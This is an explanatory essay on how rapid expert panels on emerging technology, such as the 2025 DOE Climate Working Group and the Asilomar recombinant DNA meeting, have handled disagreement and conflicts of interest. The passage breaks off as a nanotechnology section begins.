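# How rapid expert panels on emerging technology have handled disagreement and conflicts of interest

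## What a rapid expert panel is and the rules it works under

A rapid expert panel is a group of specialists who advise on an urgent question within days to about a year. Some panels are ad hoc: an official or a few scientists assemble them for one question, and they dissolve after answering it. Others are set up by a standing body, such as a national academy or a health agency, which already has a list of names and a set of rules. Governments and scientists have turned to such panels when a new technology or disease caused alarm faster than ordinary research or legislation could respond. Examples include gene splicing in the 1970s, nanotechnology in the 2000s, pandemic influenza, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, Covid-19 and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The panels' advice usually has no legal force, but it matters because officials who must act soon often have little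 other guidance. The difficulty is that the people who know most about a new technology tend to be those who build it, make their living researching it or have already taken a public position on it.

### What speed costs

An organiser with eight weeks cannot do everything that an organiser with several years can: advertise for members, read their declarations of interest, send drafts to outside reviewers and call another meeting when members disagree.

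A recent American case shows how a fast panel limits what it covers, though its subject was climate science and not a new technology. In spring 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five researchers to review the effects of greenhouse gases on the American climate. This Climate Working Group started in early April with a deadline of 28 May. One member, Koonin, circulated a draft to the others (*Responses to DOE reviewers*, 2025). In its preface, the five conceded that they "could not comprehensively review all topics" and had kept to subjects within their own competence. Another member, Curry, also wrote that the members' expertise was a factor in choosing topics (*Climate science is baaaack*, 2025). Whoever picks the members of a small, fast panel therefore also partly decides which questions it addresses.

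Review was reduced too. Eight scientists and administrators from the energy department read the draft, and the group made what Curry called "fairly minor changes". A third member, Ross McKitrick, told E&E News, in *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss*, that the timeline was "a bit tight" but long enough to deal with every comment. After publication, more than 85 scientists and other experts responded with a 459-page rebuttal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). Much of the argument took place in public after publication, whereas a slower process might have allowed it beforehand. The short timeline may not explain all of this, because all five members were known for questioning mainstream climate science and might well have written a similar report given two years.

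### Three choices every panel makes

Panel members can appoint themselves, be appointed by a sponsor, or be recruited through an open call. Self-appointment is the fastest because the people who first notice a hazard can start immediately. Dworkin (1978), in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, called the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on gene splicing "self-appointed leaders". Appointment by a sponsor is nearly as fast, and the sponsor is committed to considering what the panel writes. An open call takes weeks but brings in people the organisers don't already know.

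A sponsor who appoints a panel's members can influence its conclusions without editing its report. Wright wrote in the foreword to the climate report that he "exerted no control over their conclusions", and the five members confirmed that nobody in government had edited them. Even if both statements are true, they don't rule out influence through the choice of members or the task they were given. In emails quoted in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026), a political official told the members that their "exact charge" was to update the science behind one regulatory finding, which the Environmental Protection Agency was then preparing to repeal. The Fund was suing the government at the time and chose which emails to highlight, but the quoted words are the official's own.

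Panels can report disagreement through a consensus statement, a recorded vote, a minority statement or a mixture of these. A consensus statement is a single text in the name of the whole panel. Officials find it the easiest kind of advice to use, but it doesn't show how close the argument was. A recorded vote is a published count of members for and against, with or without names. It is quick and shows the margin, but not the reasons. In a minority statement, members explain where they disagree with the panel's conclusion, either under their own names or in an attributed passage. This gives the reasons, but it takes more time to draft and lets a sponsor pick whichever side suits it. The climate group mixed these approaches. Its members approved their report line by line, yet Curry said that it was not a "consensus seeking" document and that it described areas of disagreement. Line-by-line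 approval still gives each member something close to a veto over each sentence.

**What to do about interests.** A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal interest that could distort a member's judgement, or that outsiders could reasonably suspect of doing so. Organisers have four main responses:

- Disclosure: the member states the interest, either to the organisers in confidence or to the public.
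- Recusal: the member steps out of the discussion or vote that the interest touches.
- Exclusion: the person doesn't join the panel at all.
- Balance: the organisers seat people with opposing views and interests, and rely on them to check one another.

Disclosure is the easiest of the four ways to handle conflicts of interest, but whether it improves the advice is an empirical question. Excluding experts who have conflicts is the most thorough method, though it also deprives the panel of the most knowledge.

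### Money, convictions and the convener

These responses suit some kinds of interest better than others. A member who owns shares in a company that the panel's advice could ruin has a financial conflict. An intellectual commitment is a member's public position or research programme on the question before the panel, which many rule books call bias and handle separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science over several years at a time, is not a rapid panel, but its policy distinguishes the two more explicitly than most. Under IPCC (2024), a person has a conflict if they "could secure a direct and material gain" through a report's conclusions. The policy treats a strongly held view that brings no personal gain as bias, to be remedied by a balanced team of authors.

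The line between conflict of interest and bias is clear enough for a shareholder and for an unpaid campaigner. It is less clear for a scientist whose laboratory will close if the panel recommends a moratorium. The broader paragraph before the one on bias covers any current "professional, financial or other interest" that could significantly impair objectivity, so the scientist plausibly has a conflict under that paragraph but might not have one under the next. A background paper for the IPCC's 33rd session listed two tests from the US National Research Council that fit this case better: how far a person would be reviewing their own work or their employer's, and whether there are signs of a fixed position.

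A convener has an institutional conflict of interest when it also funds or promotes the work its panel reviews, and members' declarations cannot remove that conflict. The National Academies' *Composition and Balance, Conflict of Interest, and Independence* accordingly treats members' independence from project sponsors separately from their conflicts of interest. A milder form of the problem concerns the staff who serve a panel. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the panel's secretariat is part of a UN office with its own policy mandate.

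### An invented case: ten experts, six with a stake

Suppose that only ten people in the world understand a certain laboratory hazard, and that six of them would lose their salaries if the research stopped. A government wants to know within a month whether to stop the research. Of the four without a financial stake, three have campaigned for a ban and one thinks the work should continue. Suppose also, a little cynically, that the six will vote to continue because of their salaries.

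If all ten members serve, the panel votes 7–3 to continue, whether or not they disclose their interests. If they do disclose them and the panel publishes a recorded vote with names, readers can see that six of the seven votes to continue came from people with a stake. Readers would learn much less from the same six declarations if the panel published only a consensus statement.

If the six recuse themselves from the vote, the result flips to 3–1 for stopping, without any new evidence about the hazard. The financial conflicts are gone, but the remaining members' intellectual commitments now determine the outcome. Excluding the six entirely gives the same count, and the remaining four also lose what the six know about how the experiments go wrong in practice.

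Choosing the panel at random doesn't help much either. Of the 252 possible panels of five, 186, or about 74%, include at least three of the six. A deliberately balanced panel, with all four independents and four of the six, could vote 5–3 to continue, because one of the independents agrees with the laboratories. Or the government could appoint outsiders from neighbouring fields as judges and hear all ten experts as witnesses. That is probably the best arrangement in theory, but the outsiders would have only a month, and they would have to learn the subject first.

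If the same agency pays the six and chooses the panel, it also has an interest in the result, and none of these arrangements addresses that interest.

### The standing rules

The main American law on such panels is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which covers most groups that a federal agency or the president sets up or uses to get advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2010), Congress passed it because many citizens and legislators thought that the existing committees were wasteful, escaped proper oversight and too often met behind closed doors. The current text, U.S. Congress' *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), requires membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and bars the appointing authority and special interests from inappropriately influencing the advice. A committee must file a charter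 before it meets. Its meetings are announced in advance and open to the public, and the chair certifies detailed minutes. An agency head may close a session on certain grounds but must give the reasons in writing. The Act exempts the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve, among others, but has no exemption for urgency.

The balance rule is weaker than it sounds. Congress wrote it as one of its guidelines for legislation that creates committees. Those guidelines apply to committees that agencies create only "to the extent they are applicable", a phrase the Act never defines, as the National Academies have pointed out. Courts have mostly either declined to enforce the rule or deferred heavily to the agency.

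The Act itself has no conflict-of-interest rule for agency committees, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from ACUS, which advises the US government on administrative procedure. Members who serve as experts usually count as "special government employees" and fall under a criminal conflict-of-interest statute, but the appointing official can exempt them if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. Members who represent an interest group fall outside that statute. In 2004 the congressional audit office, GAO, found agencies appointing people as "representatives" of their fields of expertise, which spared them the conflict review that experts are supposed to undergo.

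The Climate Working Group case tested how well the Act constrains a rapid panel. Records showed that the group had met in secret at least 18 times. The energy department argued that its five members had only met to exchange facts with an official, and that the case was moot because the group had since disbanded. On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young rejected both arguments and declared that the group "was a Federal Advisory Committee", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). But the ruling came six months after the report, and the Environmental Protection Agency had by then used the report in its proposal to repeal the finding. The Los Angeles Times reported that, according to the energy department, the judge also refused to stop the department from using the report or keeping it online.

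A separate section of the Act covers committees of the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government under a federal charter. An agency may not use their advice unless the Academy has published the members' names and short biographies, given the public a chance to comment on them, and worked free of the agency's control. The Academy must also make its best efforts to keep out anyone with a relevant conflict, unless it discloses the conflict "promptly and publicly" and determines that it is "unavoidable". The *NAS Council Policy Statement on Objectivity, Independence, and Excellence* (2024) also promises that experts other than the authors will review every product before release. A short deadline reduces the time for this review in particular.

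Practice has lagged behind the written rules. Taylor reported in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* that the Academies began printing authors' conflicts in the reports themselves only in 2017, after revelations that committee members had not disclosed ties to industry. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021), a watchdog group, wanted the Academies to disqualify anyone with a current financial interest and to justify each exception in public.

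European drug regulation has gone furthest towards openness. Under the policy of the European Medicines Agency (2024), in force since May 2025, the agency publishes every expert's declaration of interests and CV on its website, and its committees' minutes list the restrictions it applied. People who currently work for a pharmaceutical company, advise it on general matters or own its shares generally cannot take part. Past employment leads to restrictions for three years. The agency's Emergency Task Force must meet the same independence requirements despite working at speed. A European patients' federation, EFA (2025), warned that the new rules could exclude patient experts, who are already few, because they had also advised companies on what patients need.

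By contrast, IPCC authors disclose their interests on confidential forms. The leadership of the relevant working group reviews the forms and may refer them to a standing conflict-of-interest committee. The secretariat destroys them five years after the end of the assessment cycle. Only current interests count. Authors can resolve a conflict by selling the relevant asset or recusing themselves. A conflict is made public only if it cannot be resolved and the committee lets the author stay on anyway.

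All these rule books make provision for irreplaceable experts, but the six scientists in the invented case would fare differently under each. An American agency could waive the conflict and let all six vote. The Academy could seat those whose conflicts it found unavoidable, with public notice. The IPCC could keep an author who made a "unique contribution", if it judged the conflict manageable and published its reasons. The European Medicines Agency could call company employees as "expert witnesses", who testify and leave before the deliberation. Its rules on research money are less strict. A company grant to a member's institution bars the member from leading an assessment of that company's products, but not from ordinary membership. For a new technology this may be the main weakness, since many of the people with the most to lose from a moratorium work in universities and own no shares.

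The advisory committee law covers disagreement in much less detail. Minutes must describe the matters discussed and the conclusions reached, but the Act does not require a committee to publish votes or dissents. The section on the Academy requires a brief summary of closed meetings, with the names of those present and the topics discussed, but the summary does not have to include who disagreed.

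## Recombinant DNA: the Asilomar meeting and the committees that followed, 1974–1984

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They can put it into a bacterium, which copies the DNA as it multiplies and may also make the protein the DNA encodes. In 1973 the technique became easy enough for many laboratories to try, and nobody knew whether some of the new bacteria would be dangerous. The scientists who took up the question had almost none of the rules described above. They picked one another, stopped some of their own experiments, and ran the meeting that settled how to resume them.

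### The Berg letter

The alarm started with an experiment planned in 1971 by Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University. She meant to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught her on a summer course, contacted Berg and insisted that the work stop. Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended it that winter, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Mertz also had doubts, and said in 1977 that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for its benefit.

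In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told a conference about his work with Stanley Cohen of Stanford. They had joined two plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria, and the bacteria had copied the combined plasmid. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences asking for an expert panel. The Academy put Berg in charge of it and so, in the words of Time's *Doomsday*, "bounced the problem right back to the molecular biologists".

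According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg chose the other members from people who had attended a meeting on laboratory hazards in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The group met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. Its members were Berg, David Baltimore, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, James Watson, Sherman Weissman and Norton Zinder. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July. By then Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness had joined, bringing the number of signatories to 11. The notes to the letter cite experiments by all four, so the people asking for a pause included the researchers who were furthest ahead.

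The signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment voluntarily:

- Type 1: making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have.
- Type 2: joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" advised care, but no halt, for experiments with other animal DNA. It asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines. It also called for an international meeting early the next year. It conceded that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". It reported no disagreement among its signatories and declared no interests.

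Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's history, everyone observed the pause. Some Europeans suspected the motives behind it. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, quote Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zurich, who had heard a colleague describe the American position as a "closed shop", in which the Americans had got the first interesting results and would carry on exploring them while the moratorium kept everyone else out. Weissmann passed this on "rightly or wrongly", and there is no evidence that the signatories cheated. But a pause affects competitors differently. Yi argues that Berg's earlier decision to stop his work with tumour viruses had inadvertently given Cohen and Boyer, who used bacterial plasmids, their chance to overtake him.

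### Who got an invitation

Berg, Baltimore, Roblin, Singer and the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner organised the international meeting. A sixth appointee, Niels Jerne, took no part. The Academy sponsored the meeting, and the NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for it. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues wrote in the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that they had limited attendance to allow a frank discussion. They invited people the session chairs had chosen, people who were doing or considering recombinant DNA research, and experts on the hazards. Of the 155 participants, 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media.

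These criteria produced a panel of users. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that scientists from Merck, General Electric and the drug company Searle attended as well as academics. Four lawyers also attended. One of them, Dworkin, estimated that the scientists outnumbered the policy experts by about 35 to one. Another, Daniel Singer, was Maxine Singer's husband.

Accounts differ on whether the best-organised critics boycotted the meeting or were not invited, and both could be true of different people. These critics belonged to Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists who wanted the public to have much more say over research. Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010) contrasts them with a larger, reformist camp that also wanted open discussion but thought scientists should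 take the lead in proposing policy. Dworkin wrote that the organisers had invited their opponents, who boycotted the meeting and sent an open letter. According to Yi, a session organiser asked one of the critics, the MIT biologist Ethan Signer, about the risks of organisms that combined bacterial DNA with that of higher organisms. Signer proposed to talk instead about the prospects of genetic engineering, including eugenics and control over the direction of research, and was not invited.

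Dworkin also explained why a critic might reasonably refuse to attend. Critics at the meeting would have had little hope of blocking any statement or winning one against the research. Their other options, joining a compromise or dissenting from the majority, would have lent legitimacy to a decision to go ahead and to a procedure they thought left out the public. Anyone who tries to achieve balance by invitation faces this problem, since people who expect to lose may prefer not to be counted as participants.

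### Three days of science and a morning of votes

Three working groups did much of the work before the Asilomar meeting. The groups, which covered plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms, each met once or twice to choose speakers and draft recommendations. Stanley Falkow, a member of the plasmid group, felt that the virologists had too much influence. He later complained that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms.

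Baltimore opened the meeting on Monday 24 February 1975 by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and of military uses. The first involved values and politics, which he thought might obscure the technical discussion of hazards. Everyone knew that the meeting had to decide whether to lift the pause, but the only time scheduled for policy before the last morning was a short talk on Monday afternoon and a session on Wednesday night. In between, scientists showed slides and asked one another technical questions. Dworkin recalled that when someone in the audience raised a question of policy, the chairs ignored it or ruled it out of order. Alexander Capron, another of the lawyers, told Michigan Public (2025) that he remembered scientists queuing at a payphone to pass on the latest advances, "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work".

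Baltimore reportedly wanted the scientists to agree on rules so that the government would not impose its own. Dworkin heard speakers repeat that it was crucial to avoid outside control, though he didn't name them. In their report to the Academy, the organisers mentioned no such motive and described the meeting's purpose as reviewing the science and discussing how to deal with the hazards. The two accounts are fairly close, since Berg's committee had itself asked the NIH, a government agency, for guidelines, and the organisers attached to their report an outline of how compliance might be monitored. They seem to have wanted the NIH, their main funder, to write the rules on their advice, and to have feared that Congress would write them without it. Cobb, too, thinks that most participants accepted restrictions because they expected federal regulation to be harsher.

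The lawyers finally spoke on Wednesday night. Capron criticised the participants for avoiding the policy questions they had come to answer. Dworkin told them they might be liable if their work injured anyone, a point that lawyers would have found elementary but that frightened the scientists. The organisers then worked most of the night on a draft statement, and several of them told Dworkin the next day that the talk of liability had greatly influenced it.

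Participants received the draft, about 2,500 words long, at 8.30 on Thursday morning. Discussion began at nine and had to end by noon. Berg presented the text, and the participants discussed each provision and voted on it by a show of hands. People proposed amendments so fast that Dworkin found them difficult, if not impossible, to write down. When someone asked for something to be repeated or discussed more fully, the organisers answered that time was short and that the wording did not have to be perfect, because this was not a "legal" document. Shortly before noon the meeting adopted the statement by an overwhelming majority.

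The central idea was to match the precautions to the estimated risk. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues defined four levels of containment. At the lowest, staff wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. The highest required air locks, showers on leaving, and treatment of the exhaust air. From the second level up, researchers were also to use biological barriers, in the form of bacteria and plasmids that could barely survive outside the laboratory, or to adopt them as they became available. The moratorium ended for most experiments but continued for DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, for toxin genes, and for cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

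Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, complained that the organisers were railroading the meeting. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter but since changed his mind, heckled during a discussion of the risks that nobody could measure them. Grace (2015) wrote in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that Lederberg, Watson and Cohen voted against the organisers' document at the end. She was writing 40 years later and mistakenly described Cohen as a Nobel laureate, so her list is weaker evidence than an eyewitness account. Dworkin wrote that Lederberg complained but the other participants did not.

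Although participants at Asilomar voted, the published statement reads like a consensus. It names none of the three and includes no vote count or minority statement. The closest it comes to recording dissent is a sentence that concedes that "our assessments of the risks" of different lines of research "may differ", and adds that few participants, if any, thought the method free from any risk. Cobb says that Watson saw no danger at all. In their separate report to the Academy, the organisers acknowledged "contrary views", especially about how large the risks were and how to deal with them, but again gave no names or numbers.

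The final text differed slightly from the one participants had voted on. With their agreement, the organisers revised it after the meeting to reflect the votes, the discussion and later written comments. They dropped one section that the participants had never discussed. Tape recordings could have shown how close each vote was, but the organisers had promised to use them only for the archive and asked the Academy to forbid copying. The tapes had been released by the meeting's fiftieth anniversary.

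### The patent application

Most of the participants apparently did not know that Stanford had a financial interest in the technique. In May 1974 Niels Reimers, who ran the university's technology licensing, read a newspaper article about the commercial promise of gene cloning and approached several scientists. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen hesitated and then agreed. He filed an invention disclosure with the university on 24 June, a month before *Science* published the letter he and Boyer had signed. In November Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method, naming Cohen and Boyer as inventors.

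Two of Cohen and Boyer's co-authors, Robert Helling and John Morrow, who had worked in Berg's laboratory, refused to sign away any claim to be inventors. On 23 January 1975 Morrow wrote to Berg and asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent work that the NIH had mainly funded. On 10 February, two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers reported to a Stanford administrator on talks with the university's biochemists, who worried about how the university would look if it filed for a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". The options discussed in Berg's office were to hand the invention to an outside body, abandon the patent, or proceed as planned.

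Stanford proceeded with the patent, and Berg kept quiet about it. Cobb writes that Berg was "horrified" to learn of it a few weeks before the meeting, and that if it had become public, people would have seen self-regulation as a way to get rich quick. Yi's account suggests Berg was a little less surprised, since Reimers had already sounded him out in 1974. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) adds that disclosure would probably have scuttled the meeting, but the article retells other people's research, and nobody can know.

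It is unclear how many people at Asilomar knew about the patent application. Yi writes in one place that the research community was not widely aware of it before or during the meeting, and in another that news of it circulated there. Both statements could be true if the news spread privately among a few people. Helling asked Cohen about the patent during the meeting, and Cohen refused to discuss it. A reporter for *Rolling Stone* described a man hiding "like a newly busted big-time mobster", and Cohen later admitted that he was the man. Neither Yi nor Cobb describes any announcement to all the participants.

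Cohen wrote just before the meeting that the university had taken the initiative and that he would not gain personally, and Stanford's lawyer said the same of both inventors. If so, Stanford had the clearest financial interest, but Berg, Cohen, Davis and Hogness still had a conflict of interest because they all worked there. The patent may not have influenced everyone in the same way. If Grace is right, Cohen voted against the document that allowed most of the research to resume. He may have thought its restrictions were scientifically unjustified, bad for the value of the invention, or both. Without a recorded vote and a public declaration of interests, no participant could have asked him at the time which reason he had.

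On 31 March 1975 the US patent office accepted most of the claims on the method in an initial decision. In April 1976 Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make drugs such as human insulin in bacteria. Cohen became a scientific adviser to Cetus, another young biotechnology company. At a symposium at MIT that June, other scientists accused Cohen of trying to control the research through the patent. He replied that Stanford would require industrial licensees to follow the NIH's safety guidelines, which did not otherwise bind private companies. He told Reimers privately that he would not object if Stanford dropped the patent.

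The competition put some strain on the guidelines. In early 1977 a researcher in a UCSF laboratory cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February, kept working with the clones for a time, and then destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech legally avoided the same rules by paying chemists to build an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines on natural animal DNA did not cover. Yi suggests that without Asilomar a different team might have won the race for human insulin.

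The anniversary histories also describe another kind of undisclosed interest. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the secret biological weapons programme that their country had recently begun. Military use was one of the two subjects that Baltimore had ruled out.

### Letting outsiders in

The NIH committee that Berg's group had asked for, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, first met immediately after Asilomar. It spent a year turning the statement into detailed guidelines, which the NIH published in the summer of 1976. Scientists dominated the committee. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, an article in Science for the People's magazine, objected that most of those who drafted the guidelines were already using the technique or planned to. They also alleged that some of the committee's advisers had direct commercial interests,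 though that charge comes from committed opponents. Roy Curtiss, a leading researcher in the field, made a milder version of the point at an NIH public hearing. He said that people might think scientists had a vested interest in the rules, and that the NIH should consult a wider group.

Not every committee member agreed. Park and Thacher quote one, Sidney Udenfriend, who directed the Roche Institute for Molecular Biology. He worried that scientists would open themselves up to "all kinds of things" if they let outsiders question their work on DNA.

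In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at the second-highest level of containment. After crowded hearings, the city council imposed a six-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and asked for a citizens' review board. The city manager picked Cambridge residents who had no personal or professional interest in the research. They included a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, an engineer, a businessman and a homemaker. The first chair, who was also the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

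The board resembled the panel of outside judges in the invented case of the ten experts, but it had four months instead of one. It met every two weeks and heard 75 hours of testimony from NIH officials, prominent supporters of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. It recommended allowing the research under stricter conditions than the NIH's. It also called for checks on whether engineered organisms escaped, a citywide biohazards committee and a federal register of laboratory workers that researchers could use to look for diseases that took years to appear. The council turned the board's recommendations into a city ordinance.

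Sheldon Krimsky, a board member who later wrote a history of the controversy, thought the board had refuted those who doubted that citizens could follow a complex technical debate. He noted that many of the scientists' reassurances rested on analogy and extrapolation from little data. Park and Thacher were pleased too, but warned that the method depended on the official who picked the members. They also credited a vocal minority of local scientists who opposed the research, without whom the board would have heard no rival experts.

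The NIH was slower to broaden its own committee. In late 1978, after prodding from the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, NIH director Donald Fredrickson enlarged it and added members from outside science. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee, wrote in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, *The Recombinant DNA Controversy* (2001), that people then came to see it as broadly representative of public opinion. He also praised it for meeting in public and publishing large amounts of material.

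The committee still belonged to an agency that both funded and regulated the research, which is an institutional conflict of interest. Walters acknowledged that separating the two jobs had theoretical advantages, but thought the combination had worked well in practice. Laboratories followed the guidelines because they could lose their grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without authorisation, and Fredrickson imposed harsh penalties that affected his NIH funding for years. A separate regulator with no money to withhold would have needed new legal powers to do the same. But the threat of losing grants worked only on people who depended on the NIH, so it did not constrain private companies.

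Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, set up in 1976, included outsiders from the start. It followed a government working party that had reported to Parliament in January 1975, a month before Asilomar. The group reviewed proposed experiments one at a time. Its members were scientists, trade union nominees, representatives of employers, and people appointed to speak for the public interest. The unions had an obvious claim to seats, since laboratory staff would be the first to fall ill if an experiment went wrong.

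Commercial secrecy complicated this arrangement. Firms had to describe their planned experiments to the group, and they feared that a leak would help competitors or ruin a later patent application, because an invention usually can't be patented once it is public. But a union member who could not tell laboratory staff about the hazards they faced could not represent them well. The American committee faced a similar problem a few years later, when Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted plans for large-scale production. Its members had to decide whether to close meetings that had until then been open. This dilemma is hard to avoid, because recusal can deal with a member who works for a rival firm but not with a firm's need to keep its evidence secret. In 1984 a committee under Britain's workplace safety regulator replaced the group.

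### Falmouth and the relaxing of the rules

By 1977 many biologists thought the guidelines were too strict. Much of the argument concerned K12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. As Peterson explains, biologists generally believed that K12 could no longer live outside laboratory cultures. In June 1977 about 50 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence. Their chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, then wrote to Fredrickson that the participants had unanimously agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K12 into an epidemic pathogen.

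Some participants protested that Gorbach's summary overstated the agreement. They accepted that K12 itself was unlikely to cause an epidemic, but said the meeting had reached no consensus on whether it might pass its new DNA to hardier wild strains in the gut. Gorbach may have been right about the first question and still have reassured readers too much, because most would have taken "K12 is safe" to cover both. The workshop's papers came out only in 1978, and until then officials and legislators had to rely largely on the letter. A short list of the questions discussed, with the number of participants who agreed on each, would have taken perhaps an afternoon to prepare.

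The rules loosened unevenly. Walters blamed the delays of 1976–1978 more on the lack of a clear procedure for revising the original guidelines than on their strictness. Without one, every proposed change looked like a violation. By early 1979 Singer, who had co-signed the first warning in 1973, was complaining that the guidelines were not being relaxed fast enough. In 1980 and 1981 some of the Asilomar organisers supported proposals to abolish the NIH committee and turn the remaining rules into a voluntary code. Fredrickson and the committee's new chair, the former congressman Ray Thornton, kept the committee and relaxed the rules further. By about 1982 it had largely finished the task the Asilomar organisers had foreseen, and its members turned to proposals for human gene therapy.

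The organisers changed their minds after gaining several years of evidence, and their 1975 statement had promised that the standards would change as knowledge improved. A critic could still read the change as self-interest, since they wanted fewer restrictions on their own research. Europeans also pushed for looser rules. Cassata and de Chadarevian found that a committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization, an association of leading biologists, influenced both the first American guidelines and their later dismantling. By the time the rules loosened, a European laboratory in Heidelberg had built an expensive high-containment facility, which soon became obsolete.

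### Did a narrow agenda settle the outcome?

Dworkin thought that nobody at Asilomar raised the most basic question, whether anyone should do this research at all. By February 1975 the technique existed and had excited biologists everywhere, so he doubted that raising the question would have achieved much. Other critics, whom Yi cites, objected that the organisers had reduced a social question to a technical one, which they then reserved for themselves. A scientist who attended later said that the meeting had done "little or nothing" about the effects of big business on universities and society.

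Dworkin added an argument about conflicts of interest that applies even if no one behaved badly. When scientists decide which controls will apply to scientists, they can easily be accused of self-interest and cannot disprove it. On an issue this controversial, he argued, a decision-maker must avoid such a charge, even an unfounded one. He also gave the organisers considerable credit for holding up their own work, alerting the public and letting in the press, and he found it hard to believe that any of them was better off for it.

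The feared harms, such as ordinary bacteria turning into deadly pathogens, did not appear, and the technique became routine in most molecular biology laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists' *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* describes the hazards, in retrospect, as "extremely low or non-existent". Walters agreed that the research had posed no unique dangers, and estimated that Asilomar and the NIH committee had delayed it by two or three years at most. He still defended the caution because nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the risk. Berg was less sure. In a March 1977 television interview quoted in Distillations magazine, he said that the pause had been right "in that time and place" but that he did not know whether he would call for it again.

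This reply is a good answer to anyone who wanted to ban the research because of the danger of infection, but a much weaker defence of the procedure. If the bacteria were harmless all along, any committee, however it was chosen, would have had the same safety record. The reply also doesn't address the subjects that Baltimore and the other organisers kept off the agenda. Leaving out weapons may not have mattered much, since Grace reports that Baltimore later considered natural organisms still more promising as weapons than artificial ones. The commercial consequences, however, were large and arrived within 14 months of the meeting, when Boyer and Swanson founded Genentech.

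The Cambridge board is a partial test of whether self-interest decided the result. Its members had no stake in the research, heard from both sides and spent far longer on policy than the scientists at Asilomar had. They too allowed the work to proceed, with extra precautions, which makes it less likely that the scientists' interests had seriously distorted their main conclusion about safety. But the city had asked the board only about immediate risks to public health, and Park and Thacher regretted that it never examined who would profit or what uses the technology would have. The scientists had given a similar answer to a similarly narrow question, so the choice of question probably mattered more than the choice of members.

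Asilomar still became a model, and researchers concerned about AI chose the same site for a meeting in 2017. When about 300 people gathered there in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, the organisers invited critics of biotechnology, social scientists and members of Indigenous populations, and gave up on producing a single statement. Participants wrote nearly 30 short texts, which they called "entreaties", and the organisers published the 27 that at least 10% of attendees endorsed. Two of these set out the arguments on each side of using genetic engineering in conservation, the subject on which people disagreed most stubbornly. The low threshold let people publish minority views without winning a majority, but an official looking for advice would have had to choose among 27 texts.

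The organisers invited a wide range of people and put gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments that may make a virus more dangerous, on the list of topics. But Cobb, who attended, reports that the participants hardly discussed it.

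## Nanotechnology: the Royal Society and National Research Council panels, 2003–2009

Nanotechnology means making materials and devices with parts measured in billionths of a metre, a scale at which ordinary substances can behave in unfamiliar ways. By 2003 governments were spending heavily on it. Toxicologists warned that manufactured nanoparticles might harm workers who inhaled them, while other people worried about hypothetical machines that would copy themselves without limit and reduce the living world to "grey goo".

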